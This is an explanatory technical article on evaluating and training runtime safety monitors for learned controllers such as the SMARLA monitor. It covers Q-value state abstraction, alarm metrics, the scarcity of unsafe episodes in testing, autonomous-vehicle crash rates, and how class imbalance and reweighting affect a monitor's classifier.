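# Evaluating runtime safety monitors for learned controllers when unsafe episodes are scarce

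## How a safety monitor is built from a controller's test episodes

A runtime safety monitor is software that observes a system in operation, such as a car, an aircraft or a robot, and raises an alarm when it detects or predicts a violation of a safety requirement. The alarm usually triggers a fallback, such as emergency braking or a return of control to a human driver. Monitors matter more when machine learning has produced part of the control software, because engineers cannot determine a neural network's behaviour by reading its code, and pre-deployment tests cover only some of the situations the system will meet.

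Many of these monitors also use machine learning. They learn which patterns tend to precede a violation from recorded runs of the controller, some of which ended in one. A well-trained controller seldom produces runs that end in a violation, so its developers have few examples for training the monitor or checking that it works. The shortage worsens as the controller improves.

### Controllers, episodes and monitors

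A learned controller is a program that chooses a system's actions step by step, using a rule learned in training, called its policy. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions in an environment, often a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy to increase the total reward. This procedure does not guarantee safety. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that even a controller that has stopped exploring and takes the best action it knows may choose an unsafe one.

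In a simulation of a three-lane highway, a learned controller drives one car. At every time step it receives the state, which consists of the positions and speeds of its own car and the vehicles nearby, and picks an action: change lane, accelerate, brake or carry on. An episode is one run, from an initial state to a state in which the controller can take no further action. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023), which presents a monitor of the same name, defines an unsafe state as one that violates at least one safety requirement, and an unsafe episode as one that contains an unsafe state. If the requirement is that the car must not collide, the crash is the unsafe state and the run that ends in it is an unsafe episode. Under this requirement, a run in which the car follows a lorry very closely throughout but never hits it counts as safe.

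What the monitor has to estimate is a risk. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, write it as a function of the path π that the system has taken so far and a horizon of h steps:

$$r^h(\pi) = \Pr(\text{a violation within the next } h \text{ steps} \mid \pi)$$

The monitor cannot compute this directly, because it receives sensor readings and not the true state of the world. Instead, it maps the readings so far to a number between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm when that number exceeds a threshold. A model-based monitor computes this number from an explicit probabilistic model of the system and its surroundings. A model-free monitor, such as SMARLA, is a classifier that has learned from recorded data alone. Skurka and colleagues observe that such classifiers typically need many samples and are often inaccurate. They advocate the model-based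 approach, but their point about samples is hard to dispute, because a classifier learns only from its examples and a lack of unsafe ones directly harms its performance.

### Warning and blocking

A monitor that predicts violations differs from a shield, which prevents them by controlling which actions the system may execute. Könighofer and colleagues describe two arrangements. In post-shielding, the shield checks the controller's chosen actions and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones before they reach the environment. In pre-shielding, the shield gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from. The wider field calls this kind of intervention runtime enforcement, and *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) distinguishes it from passive monitoring, which aims to detect and report violations.

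A shield must intervene before an unsafe outcome becomes unavoidable. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a car heading towards a cliff. The shield must slow the car long before the edge, so it must rule out every state from which the car can no longer avoid going over. Working out those states requires at least a coarse model of how the environment behaves. The shield offers a formal guarantee, but only relative to that model. Könighofer and colleagues stress that if the model omits something that matters for safety, the shield cannot protect against it.

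SMARLA needs no such model and does not change the policy. It issues a warning, and the engineers decide what the warning should trigger. There is no proof that the monitor works, so the only way to evaluate it is to run the controller and count the monitor's errors.

Monitors also differ in how much access to the controller they need. Zolfagharian and colleagues distinguish white-box monitoring, with access to the network's architecture, weights, reward function and training data; grey-box monitoring, with access to inputs, outputs and training data; and black-box monitoring, with access to observed inputs and outputs only. Safety engineers who did not build the controller often have only black-box access, and SMARLA is intended for them. SMARLA does not quite fit the black-box label, however, because it reads the controller's Q-values, the scores the controller uses to rank its possible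 actions. A controller in service only has to output the chosen action, so a supplier would have to expose the Q-values as well.

### SMARLA step by step

The Q-value Q\*(s, a) is the greatest expected total reward from state s to the end of the episode if the controller takes action a now. A controller trained by Q-learning, the family of methods that SMARLA covers, estimates this value for each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. When the simulated car closes in on a slower vehicle, a well-trained network should give "accelerate" a lower value than it did on the open road, because a collision carries a penalty. The monitor relies on such changes in Q-values. It assumes a finite set of actions and a policy that always picks the same action in the same state.

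Zolfagharian and colleagues first run the trained controller under its final policy from random initial states and record the states, actions and Q-values. They label an episode unsafe if it contains a violation and safe otherwise.

Next they shrink the state space. The simulator's states are so numerous that a classifier would rarely meet the same one twice, so the method merges states whose Q-values fall into the same buckets of width d. In a state s, each action a has a bucket number:

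$$b(s,a) = \lceil Q^*(s,a) / d \rceil$$

The brackets round up to the next whole number. Two states s₁ and s₂ belong to the same group, or abstract state, if b(s₁, a) equals b(s₂, a) for every available action a. As an invented example, suppose d is 0.2 and there are two actions. Dividing Q-values of 3.05 and 2.71 by d gives 15.25 and 13.55, which round up to 16 and 14. A state with Q-values 3.17 and 2.65 also gives 16 and 14, so the two states are in the same group. A state with 3.05 and 2.83 gives 16 and 15, so it belongs to a different group even though it matches the others on the best action.

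States are merged because, if the controller has learned the same Q-values for two states, it treats them as the same situation. This is reasonable, but Q-values measure expected reward rather than safety. If the reward function takes little account of a hazard, a dangerous state and a harmless one can end up in the same group, and no downstream classifier can then distinguish them by group alone.

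The bucket width d has to be found by experiment. Small buckets create so many groups that the classifier has too much to learn, while large buckets hide important distinctions. Zolfagharian and colleagues train the classifier at many widths on a random 70% of the episodes and score each version on the remaining 30%. They then look within the best range for the width that gives accurate predictions earliest.

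Each episode becomes a row with one entry per abstract state. The entry is 1 if the episode visited that state and 0 if it did not. The row does not record the order of the visits. A variant that counts visits keeps more information but has a larger feature space.

The classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree is trained on episodes sampled with replacement and considers a random subset of the entries at each split. The forest averages the trees' outputs to estimate the probability that the episode is unsafe. Zolfagharian and colleagues preferred it to a neural network because it is light enough to run on drones and other small devices. In their experiments, a prediction took a few milliseconds.

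In operation the monitor repeats the encoding at every time step t, using the abstract states visited so far. Early in an episode nearly all the entries are still 0, and they switch to 1 as the run goes on. If the controller enters an abstract state that never occurred in the training data, the monitor ignores it. (The alternative is to stop the system, which is safer and more disruptive.) The forest then returns a mean probability X̄(t), with an interval around it:

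$$CI(t) = \bar{X}(t) \pm 1.96 \times \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the individual trees' predictions and m the number of trees. The alarm rule can compare the threshold, 50% in the main experiments, with the mean, with the lower end of the interval or with the upper end. Comparing the upper end gives earlier alarms and more false ones. Zolfagharian and colleagues chose it on the ground that a safety device should err on the side of caution.

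The width of the interval depends partly on the number of trees, which the engineer picks, so it does not measure how precisely the true risk can be estimated from a couple of hundred unsafe episodes. For example, if 100 trees return a mean of 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.25, the margin is 0.049, the upper end is 0.509, and the monitor raises an alarm. If the engineer grows 400 trees from the same episodes and gets the same mean and spread, the margin halves, the upper end drops to about 0.485, and the monitor raises no alarm.

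### The three tasks

Zolfagharian and colleagues built the monitor for three standard exercises in reinforcement learning, all in simulation.

In Cart-Pole, a cart moves left or right on a track to keep a pole upright, for at most 200 time steps. The episode ends early if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. Only moving too far from the centre counts as unsafe, so an episode that ends only because the pole tilts too far fails the task but is still safe. After 70,000 training steps, the controller kept the pole up for 193 steps on average.

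In Mountain-Car, an under-powered car starts in a valley and must rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to climb the right-hand hill. It can accelerate left, accelerate right or coast, and it receives a penalty of 1 for every step before it reaches the goal. The safety violation is crossing the left border of the environment, which represents irreparable damage to the car. A car that has gathered too much speed towards that border can no longer stop in time.

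In Highway Driving, the controller drives a car on a three-lane road. Fifteen numbers describe the car and the traffic within its range of view. An episode lasts 30 time steps unless the car hits something first. The reward favours high speed and, more weakly, the rightmost lane, and it penalises collisions. The trained controller drove without a collision for 29 steps on average.

| Task | Unsafe event | Training episodes | Unsafe | Share unsafe | Abstract states |
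|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | Cart more than 2.4 units from centre | 2,200 | 215 | 9.8% | 1,659 |
| Mountain-Car | Car crosses left border | 2,200 | 279 | 12.7% | 13,171 |
| Highway Driving | Collision | 4,000 | 222 | 5.6% | 136 |

The shares are calculated from the counts. Unsafe episodes look even scarcer when compared with the number of abstract states in the last column. In Mountain-Car, the forest has about 47 abstract states to weigh for every unsafe episode it can learn from, and in Cart-Pole it has nearly eight. Unsafe episodes outnumber abstract states only in Highway Driving. Choosing the bucket width also uses some of the unsafe episodes, since a random 30% of the data would contain only about 65 to 85 of them per task.

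Unsafe episodes are relatively easy to collect in Cart-Pole and Mountain-Car. In *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, the doctoral thesis that contains the SMARLA work, Zolfagharian (2024) notes that the standard reward functions for both do little to discourage violations, and expects far fewer violations from real-world controllers. The SMARLA paper lists the scarcity of unsafe episodes as a threat to the monitor's training and proposes drawing more of them from the late stages of the controller's own training.

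### The four outcomes of an alarm decision

To judge a monitor, its developers run the controller on new episodes and compare the alarms with what happened. An episode counts as flagged if the monitor raises an alarm at any point before the end. Zolfagharian and colleagues let every test episode continue after an alarm so that they could see its true outcome. If a driver brakes at the warning, for example, nobody finds out whether the car would have crashed.

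Each episode then has one of four outcomes. The following table sets them out for an invented test of 100 episodes.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episode | 8 (caught) | 2 (missed) | 10 |
| Safe episode | 9 (false alarm) | 81 (correctly quiet) | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of episodes that are unsafe under this controller and these operating conditions, here 10 of 100, or 10%. Recall is the share of unsafe episodes in which the monitor raises an alarm: 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe episodes in which it raises an alarm: 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that fall in unsafe episodes: 8 of 17, or 47%. Although this monitor catches most violations and raises alarms in few safe episodes, an operator who hears an alarm should expect a violation slightly less than half the time.

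Recall and the false-alarm rate are each computed from one row of the table. Precision uses both rows, so it changes when the base rate does, even if the monitor stays the same. None of the four rates accounts for timing. An alarm one step before the crash counts the same as one twenty steps before it, although only the earlier alarm leaves time to brake.

Unsafe episodes are needed for both training and testing. In training, the forest learns from them which abstract states tend to precede a violation. Others must be held out to fill the top row of the table, because a monitor tested on episodes it was trained on will look better than it is. A training episode can come from any source if it resembles the violations to come, but a test episode has to show what the final policy does under the conditions in which it will operate. For Highway Driving, Zolfagharian and colleagues had 222 unsafe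 episodes for training. Their separate test set of 1,000 episodes contained 59 unsafe ones, of which SMARLA caught 40. Its recall on that task is calculated from those 59 episodes alone, however many safe ones the test included.

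## Why test data contain so few unsafe episodes

The controller in those 59 highway crashes crashed in about one of every seventeen test episodes, a rate no operator would accept on a real road. Controllers fit for service fail far less often, so their test records contain far fewer violations. Besides good training, violations are scarce because testers mostly sample easy conditions, physical failures are expensive, and people or safety devices often step in before the outcome is known.

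### Training removes the failures it meets

When an action leads to a penalised violation, reinforcement learning lowers the value of that action in that situation, and the controller becomes less likely to repeat it. A frequent failure triggers many such corrections and tends to disappear early in training. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 episodes may trigger only two or three corrections in the whole run, or none, so it can remain in the final policy.

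Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained simulated humanoids to stand upright and counted any fall as a catastrophic failure. They then restarted the trained agents from the postures that had led to falls during training, beginning with the most recent. The median of five agents needed about 10,000 restarts to fall again, and one never fell in any of them. All five still fell occasionally from postures drawn at random, so training had corrected nearly all the failures the agents had encountered without eliminating falls.

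Liu and Feng (2024) point out in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that safer vehicles are harder to improve because they produce fewer safety-critical events to learn from. The problem is worse for developers of a monitor, who usually start collecting data when the controller is already good.

### Random tests draw mostly easy conditions

Testers usually draw starting conditions at random, as in the SMARLA experiments, because a random sample gives an unbiased picture of the situations the controller will meet. Most of those situations are easy, and a crash tends to require several ordinary circumstances at once. In one highway crash that Zolfagharian and colleagues describe, the car had moved into the rightmost lane and sped up to overtake when a slower vehicle appeared ahead of it in the same lane. If a crash requires three independent circumstances, each present in one episode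 in 20, only one episode in 8,000 will have all three.

*DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to find failures in trained controllers, used random testing as a baseline. For one controller, which parks a car in a simulated car park, random testing found an average of 0.5 new failures per run over ten runs of 50 randomly drawn layouts each.

The chance of such an empty result is easy to calculate. Suppose that each episode fails with probability p, independently of the others. It passes with probability 1 − p, so

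$$\Pr(\text{no failure in } n \text{ episodes}) = (1-p)^n$$

A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs this quantity to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

because ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small.

In the experiments of Uesato and colleagues, the median humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes. The formula gives the following chances that a test will contain no falls.

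| Test episodes | Chance of seeing no fall |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.1% |
| 10,000 | 91.3% |
| 110,000 | 36.8% |
| 300,000 | 6.5% |
| 330,000 | 5.0% |

Training this agent took fewer than 300,000 episodes. A test as long as training would therefore still have about a one in fifteen chance of containing no failures, and most tests are much shorter. Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so the tester had no basis for choosing between them.

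A single failure is also of little use for building a monitor. SMARLA's highway training set contains 222 unsafe episodes. At one fall per 110,000 episodes, collecting that many would take about 24 million episodes. Random testing took 77 hours on average to produce one fall, so producing 222 would take nearly two years of simulation at the same speed.

### Physical failures are expensive

Failures of a physical system can cause damage, unlike failures in simulation. Uesato and colleagues identify the cost of running and supervising a physical system as the main expense of evaluating it. A road test needs a car and a human test driver for every mile, even when nothing happens. They give the example of a manufacturer that considers one at-fault accident per 100 million miles unacceptable. To be reasonably confident that its car meets that standard, the manufacturer would have to drive at least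 100 million miles. By the 3/p rule, it would need to drive about 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of seeing an accident if the car's accident rate were exactly one per 100 million miles.

Provoking failures would be quicker, but each one may destroy the equipment or injure someone, so a test team cannot repeat a serious collision a few hundred times to give a classifier enough examples. Simulation avoids the damage, but a realistic simulator can be slow. *TeraSim* (2025), which presents a traffic simulator for testing automated vehicles, reports running about 6,000 episodes in 936 hours on several 36-core machines, or roughly nine minutes of elapsed time per episode.

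### Outcomes that an intervention hides

Some unsafe episodes are missing from the data because an intervention prevented them. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm and the car brakes to a safe stop, which ends the episode. The alarm may have prevented a crash, or it may have been false and the car would have continued safely without it. The log is the same in both cases, so the episode cannot be assigned to any of the four outcomes in the table.

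In the previous section's invented test of 100 episodes, the monitor caught 8 of 10 unsafe episodes and raised 9 false alarms. If every alarm had triggered a successful stop, the log would show 17 stops and the 2 crashes that the monitor missed. An analyst could count all 17 stops as safe episodes or all 17 as prevented crashes.

| | True outcomes | Every stop counted as safe | Every stop counted as a prevented crash |
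|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes | 10 | 2 | 19 |
| Of these, flagged | 8 | 0 | 17 |
| Recall | 80% | 0% | 89% |
| Precision | 47% | 0% | 100% |

Both readings are wrong, and developers cannot tell from the log alone how large the errors are. The first also makes the data unreliable for later training. If developers retrain the monitor on episodes they labelled safe because the monitor stopped them, it learns not to flag situations that it had flagged correctly.

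When a shield or a human driver overrides a learned controller, the test data do not show where the controller's own choice would have led. After a shield replaces an action, the rest of the episode shows only what the controller does following a correction. In road testing, the human driver takes over when something looks wrong. The preprint *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) cites California's 2021 reports for a rate of about one disengagement, meaning a switch from automated to manual control, per 50,000 miles. Each disengagement may or may not have prevented a crash.

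Silent running avoids the problem by recording the monitor's alarms without acting on them. Zolfagharian and colleagues did this by letting each test episode continue after an alarm. In simulation, this reveals the outcome of every episode. On the road, a human driver or another safety system still has to prevent accidents, so silent running reveals only some outcomes. An alarm was false if nobody intervened and the episode stayed safe, but if the driver braked, we can't tell whether the episode would have become unsafe.

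Liu and Feng mention a related idea, Tesla's shadow mode, which looks for rare events by comparing what the human driver did with what the driving software would have done. They add that the literature gives no details. Such a comparison finds disagreements, but the car never carries out the software's choice, so the consequences of that choice remain unknown.

Re-simulation can fill some of the gap. The developers load the situation just before the intervention into a simulator, remove the intervention and let the controller continue. If the other road users can behave in more than one way, a single rerun is not enough. If 60 of 200 reruns end in a collision, the estimated risk at the moment of the alarm is 30%. This is more informative than a yes or no, but it does not settle whether that particular episode would have been unsafe. The estimate also depends on how realistically the simulated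 traffic reacts, and a small error in another driver's path matters most just before a collision. Liu and Feng warn that inaccurate behaviour models can make a vehicle look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### Base rates in benchmarks and in service

Published test sets for monitors and related tools contain far more failures than a deployed system would produce. The SMARLA training sets are 5.6% to 12.7% unsafe. Xu and colleagues use logs from the training of three controllers, with failure rates between 2.6% and 11.5%. Even the lowest rate, from the parking controller, is inflated. It counts cars that fail to park as well as cars that collide, and it drops to 1.4% when the final controller repeats the recorded configurations.

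Experimental driving software can also be much worse than the systems people ride in. *TeraSim* measured a crash rate of 4.16 × 10⁻³ per simulated mile, or one crash every 240 miles, for the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, even though the simulator gave the module perfect information about its surroundings. That is about 2,000 times the rate the paper gives for an average human driver.

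According to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, Waymo's taxis had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by March 2026. They had 45 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than a human benchmark for the same cities, a reduction of 94%, and 707 fewer crashes causing any injury, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply that the fleet had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, compared with about 48 for the benchmark, and about 155 crashes causing any injury.

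These are the company's own figures, and its choice of benchmark affects the size of the reduction but not the low crash rate itself. Waymo's safety page gives about 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles, in line with the calculated total. According to an earlier copy of the page, Waymo ties its updates to US regulators' timetable for crash reports.

| System | Event counted | Frequency | Source |
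|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain-Car | Crosses left border | 12.7% of episodes | Zolfagharian and colleagues |
| DonkeyCar, simulated driving | Leaves the road | 11.5% of episodes | Xu and colleagues |
| Cart-Pole | Moves too far from centre | 9.8% of episodes | Zolfagharian and colleagues |
| Humanoid, training log | Falls | 7.0% of episodes | Xu and colleagues |
| Highway Driving | Collides | 5.6% of episodes | Zolfagharian and colleagues |
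| Parking, training log | Collides or fails to park | 2.6% of episodes | Xu and colleagues |
| Simulated driving, median trained agent | Hits a wall | 1 in 1,000 episodes | Uesato and colleagues |
| Humanoid, median trained agent | Falls | 1 in 110,000 episodes | Uesato and colleagues |
| Autoware Universe, simulated | Crashes | 1 per 240 miles | *TeraSim* |
| Waymo fleet | Crash with any injury | About 1 per 1.4 million miles | Calculated from Alvarez |
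| Waymo fleet | Crash with serious injury or death | About 1 per 70 million miles | Calculated from Alvarez |

Rates per mile and per episode are not directly comparable. If we assume that an episode is a five-mile taxi ride, the fleet has one injury crash in about 284,000 episodes. The SMARLA highway controller crashed in one of every 18 training episodes. The rates differ partly because the simulated task counts every collision, while the fleet figure counts only those that hurt someone. The fleet figure also includes crashes that other drivers caused. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company as making each comparison regardless of fault. A monitor that tracks only the controller's own behaviour might be unable to predict some of the crashes caused by other drivers.

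Benchmarks have high failure rates partly by design. Lenient reward functions contribute to this in Cart-Pole and Mountain-Car, but researchers also have good reason to choose tasks in which they can observe failures. Choosing such tasks makes the experiments feasible, but it gives the monitor examples that the developers of a mature system would not get from routine testing.

Human crash records are plentiful, but they are a poor substitute for records of a controller's own crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares driverless and human crashes, summarises an earlier analysis of 56.7 million Waymo miles in which collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most. A type of crash that falls by more than the total makes up a smaller share of the remaining crashes, so a good automated driver has a different mix of crashes from human drivers. A monitor trained on human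 crashes would therefore get too many examples of the kinds its controller already avoids.

### What counts as one example

The count of unsafe examples also depends on what the developers label. SMARLA labels whole episodes. Other monitors label short windows of time or single steps, which makes unsafe examples a much smaller share of the same recordings. The highway training set has 4,000 episodes averaging about 29 steps, and each unsafe episode ends with its only violation. The totals below are calculated from those figures.

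| Unit of labelling | Total | Containing a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole episode | 4,000 | 222 | 5.6% |
| Separate five-step window | About 23,200 | 222 | 0.96% |
| Single step | About 116,000 | 222 | 0.19% |

The ratio can become extreme at finer scales. Liu and Feng say the imbalance is often more than a million to one for the perception systems of automated vehicles, while the usual rebalancing methods work for ratios below a thousand to one. They also note that one misclassified camera frame may be harmless even when a run of them is dangerous. If the event to predict is a run, it is rarer than a single error.

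A developer can also label a step unsafe if a violation follows within the next five steps. Each crash then supplies up to five unsafe examples, and the highway set would have as many as 1,110, but the number of crashes stays the same. The five examples from one crash show the same cars in nearly the same positions. If some go into the training set and others into the test set, the monitor is tested on examples almost identical to those it was trained on. Whatever the unit of labelling, all the data from an episode therefore have to go into the same set.

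Labelling whole episodes avoids that problem but can mark ordinary behaviour as unsafe. Liu and Feng observe in their preprint that part of a crash trajectory may be ordinary until another road user does something dangerous. For their failure classifier, Xu and colleagues instead labelled only the final step, to avoid assigning a later outcome to earlier states.

Near misses are a further difficulty, since SMARLA's definition counts them as safe. The preprint argues that training data for driving software should include both near misses and crashes, because the software has to learn from successful escapes as well as failures. University of Michigan Engineering reports that simulation data combining the two improved one vehicle's safety performance by 90%. That result concerns the driving software, but near misses also matter to a monitor because they are the safe episodes that most resemble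 crashes. They are probably nearly as scarce as crashes in a random sample.

### When many crashes are really one

A test set can contain less information than its number of unsafe episodes suggests, because many of them may share a cause. If 50 crashes all happen because the car changes lane into the same blind spot, the fiftieth adds little to the first few. A monitor that recognises this pattern will catch all 50, so its recall will look excellent even if it can't recognise any other kind of unsafe episode.

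Statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in groups. If n examples fall into groups of equal size m, and ρ measures how alike the members of a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then the effective number of independent examples is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If 220 crashes fall into 22 groups of ten and the crashes within each group are identical, the effective number of crashes is 22. If the similarity within each group is 0.5, the effective number is 40. The formula applies to estimating an average, such as recall. It does not directly measure how much a classifier can learn from the crashes, but similarity limits training in a similar way.

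Xu and colleagues faced this problem when they compared methods of finding failures. They counted a failure as new if its starting configuration differed from that of every recorded failure after rounding to four decimal places. Under that rule, a tiny change to the starting configuration of a known failure counts as a new failure, even if the controller fails in exactly the same way. They therefore also compared how the failures unfolded, using the car's path in the parking task, the height of the torso in the humanoid task and the distance from the centre of the road in the driving task. They grouped similar failures with a clustering algorithm and scored each method by the number of groups it reached.

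Researchers must choose how many groups to use. Almost any collection of crashes includes crashes from both groups if there are only two, but small differences in the same manoeuvre may count as separate kinds of failure if there are forty. Xu and colleagues reported results for every number of groups from 2 to 40 because a single setting could have favoured one method over another.

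## What class imbalance does to a monitor's training, and what reweighting can repair

Developers who train a monitor on routine test data usually find that unsafe episodes are both a small share of the data and few in number. Either problem can occur without the other. A log of ten million episodes with 10,000 crashes has plenty of crashes to learn from, even though they make up only 0.1% of the data. If 20 of the 40 episodes in a log are crashes, the classes are balanced, but 20 crashes can cover only a few of the ways a controller fails. Reweighting and resampling change the share of unsafe episodes but don't add new ones.

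A standard formula shows how much the absolute number matters. Suppose a developer wants to know whether some measurement, such as speed, differs on average between n₁ unsafe and n₀ safe episodes. If σ is the spread of the measurement within each class, the standard error of the estimated difference is

$$SE = \sigma \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}}$$

SMARLA's highway training set has 222 unsafe and 3,778 safe episodes. Adding a million safe episodes would cut the standard error by less than 3%, while doubling the unsafe ones to 444 would cut it by 27%.

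### Why classifiers lean towards "safe"

Most classifiers learn by minimising their average loss over the training examples. Suppose a classifier has found no useful pattern and gives every episode the same probability c of being unsafe. If a share π of the episodes are unsafe, its average logarithmic loss is

$$L(c) = -\pi \ln c - (1-\pi)\ln(1-c)$$

which is smallest when c equals π. For the highway data that means 5.6% for every episode. With a 50% alarm threshold, this monitor never raises an alarm, and it is right about 94.4% of the episodes. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a survey of resampling methods, recall a real case from mammography. A decision tree reached about 97% accuracy on the data, while always predicting the common class would have scored 97.68%.

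The 5.6% is a correct estimate for an episode about which nothing else is known, but comparing it with 50% causes trouble. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of a crash by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often that evidence occurs in unsafe episodes as in safe ones. The highway odds start at 222 to 3,778, so the evidence must be 17 times as common in unsafe episodes for the score to reach 50%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it must be 999 times as common.

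Decision trees can fail more drastically: Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, observes that when all classes but one are rare, a standard tree-building program often prunes the tree to a single node that assigns everything to the common class. Random forests normally avoid this by leaving their trees unpruned, but each tree trains on a sample drawn with replacement, which contains about 63% of the original episodes. A Cart-Pole tree therefore trains on about 136 of the 215 unsafe episodes, and five successive even splits would leave about four of them in each branch. If only two of the 2,200 episodes had been unsafe, about 14% of the trees would have trained on neither.

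### Few violations and many features

The Cart-Pole data has 1,659 abstract states and only 215 unsafe episodes, so some states will look predictive by chance. Suppose, for simplicity, that exactly two episodes visited each abstract state and that the states were unrelated to safety. The chance that both episodes were unsafe is about 0.95%, so around 16 of the 1,659 states would appear only in unsafe episodes. The same calculation gives about 211 such states for Mountain-Car and fewer than one for Highway Driving. A classifier that relies on these accidental patterns overfits, doing well on its training data and worse on new episodes.

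A random forest reduces the problem by averaging many trees, but many of its splits can still miss the useful states. A common default is to try a random subset of the features at each split, with the subset's size set to the square root of the total, here about 41 of 1,659. If only ten states were informative, 78% of the splits would have none of them in their subset.

SMARLA's results do not follow these ratios closely. The monitor caught all 132 unsafe episodes in the Mountain-Car test, even though abstract states far outnumber unsafe training episodes there, and missed 19 of 59 in Highway Driving, where the ratio is lower. A car rolling too fast towards the border gives a clear signal, and many irrelevant features do little harm alongside a few strong ones. Zolfagharian and colleagues suspected that the highway features contained too little information. When they switched to visit counts,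 predictions late in the episode improved, but false alarms rose from 46 to 67. Weak features are a separate cause of missed violations, which neither rebalancing nor a longer log of the same features would fix.

The small number of violations also makes it hard to choose between versions of a monitor. With about 65 unsafe episodes in Cart-Pole's 30% hold-out, each one moves recall by 1.5 percentage points. If the true recall is 90%, the standard error is 3.7 points. If a developer tried 20 bucket widths that all had this true recall, and their scores varied independently, the best would show a recall of about 97% by luck. Scores on a shared hold-out tend to rise and fall together, which makes the exaggeration smaller, but the developer would still have little reason to prefer the top-scoring width. In Cart-Pole, Zolfagharian and colleagues found that widths from 0.1 to 0.3 all gave near-top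 accuracy on the held-out episodes.

The remedy is to choose settings on one set of episodes and measure the result on another. Researchers often skip this separation. Intharah and colleagues examined 71 studies of methods for imbalanced data and found that 35 used the evaluation results to choose the proposed method's settings or the amount of resampling. Only nine tuned them using only the training data.

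### Ordinary steps with an unsafe label

An unsafe episode often begins normally. In the Cart-Pole test, SMARLA raised its alarm at step 41 on average in the unsafe episodes it caught, with about 105 steps left, so those episodes lasted about 146 steps. If a developer trains a monitor on single steps and gives each step its episode's label, all 146 steps are labeled unsafe. If the first 40 were normal, about 27% of those labels are wrong.

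These labels do limited harm while the data keep their natural class proportions. If every Cart-Pole episode passes through the same opening state, 9.8% of the examples of that state carry the unsafe label, which is a fair estimate of the risk at that point. Balancing the classes increases the estimate to 50%, and SMARLA's alarm rule would then trigger an alarm at the start of every run.

Zolfagharian and colleagues saw a similar symptom in Highway Driving, though they had not balanced the data. With visit counts and very wide buckets, the predicted risk started above the threshold even in safe episodes and fell only as the run went on. They therefore accepted only bucket widths that kept the initial probability below the threshold. A likely cause is that crashes cut episodes short, so low visit counts are typical of crashed episodes in the training data, but every episode also starts with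 low counts.

Developers can reduce the mismatch by training the classifier on episodes cut off at random points, which resemble the partial records it will receive once deployed. Labelling only the last few steps before a violation as unsafe gives cleaner labels, but it leaves fewer unsafe examples and prevents the classifier from learning the early signs of a slow failure.

### Weights, copies and invented examples

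Class weights make errors on unsafe episodes count more. If an unsafe episode has weight w and a safe one has weight 1, then in a group of similar episodes of which a share q are unsafe, the loss-minimising output becomes

$$p_w = \frac{wq}{wq + (1-q)}$$

Weighting unsafe episodes by w multiplies the odds by w. "Balanced" weights set w to the ratio of safe to unsafe episodes, 17 for the highway data, so a group with average risk scores 50% instead of 5.6%. A 50% threshold on the weighted scores then flags the same groups as a 5.6% threshold on the original scores. If the model is flexible enough to fit every group, weighting and moving the threshold produce the same alarms. If the model is too simple to fit every group, the alarms can differ because the weights influence which groups it fits well.

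Class weights may have very little effect in a forest. Trees commonly grow until each leaf contains only one class, and such a leaf outputs 0 or 1 whatever the weights. The weights can still influence which splits the tree makes, but Elkan proves that one splitting rule is unaffected by the class proportions and argues that the effect on the other common rules is usually small. A minimum leaf size keeps the leaves mixed, so the weights can change the leaves' outputs.

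Undersampling discards safe episodes. Fully balancing the highway data would keep 222 of the 3,778 safe episodes and discard the other 94%, including most of the near misses from which a classifier learns where danger begins. The standard error formula gives an error 37% larger with one safe episode per unsafe one than with all the data, but only 2% larger with ten. A developer with millions of safe episodes can therefore discard most of them with little loss of precision.

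Some systems control the share of unsafe states in training batches without discarding any data. Ro, Lüttgen and Wolter (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning With Imperfect Safety Constraints*, trained a safety estimator for a simulated pendulum and stored safe and unsafe states in separate buffers, which lets developers choose how many of each go into a batch. They report 37% fewer violations, but that figure is for the whole estimator, not the buffers alone.

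Random oversampling keeps all the safe data and repeats each unsafe episode, about 17 times in the highway case. In a random forest, this may affect SMARLA's alarm rule, which uses the interval around the trees' mean prediction. Normally, each tree's bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the unsafe episodes, which makes the trees differ. With 17 copies of each episode, practically every tree trains on all of them. The trees' predictions may then vary less and the interval may shrink, although the developer has no new evidence about the risk.

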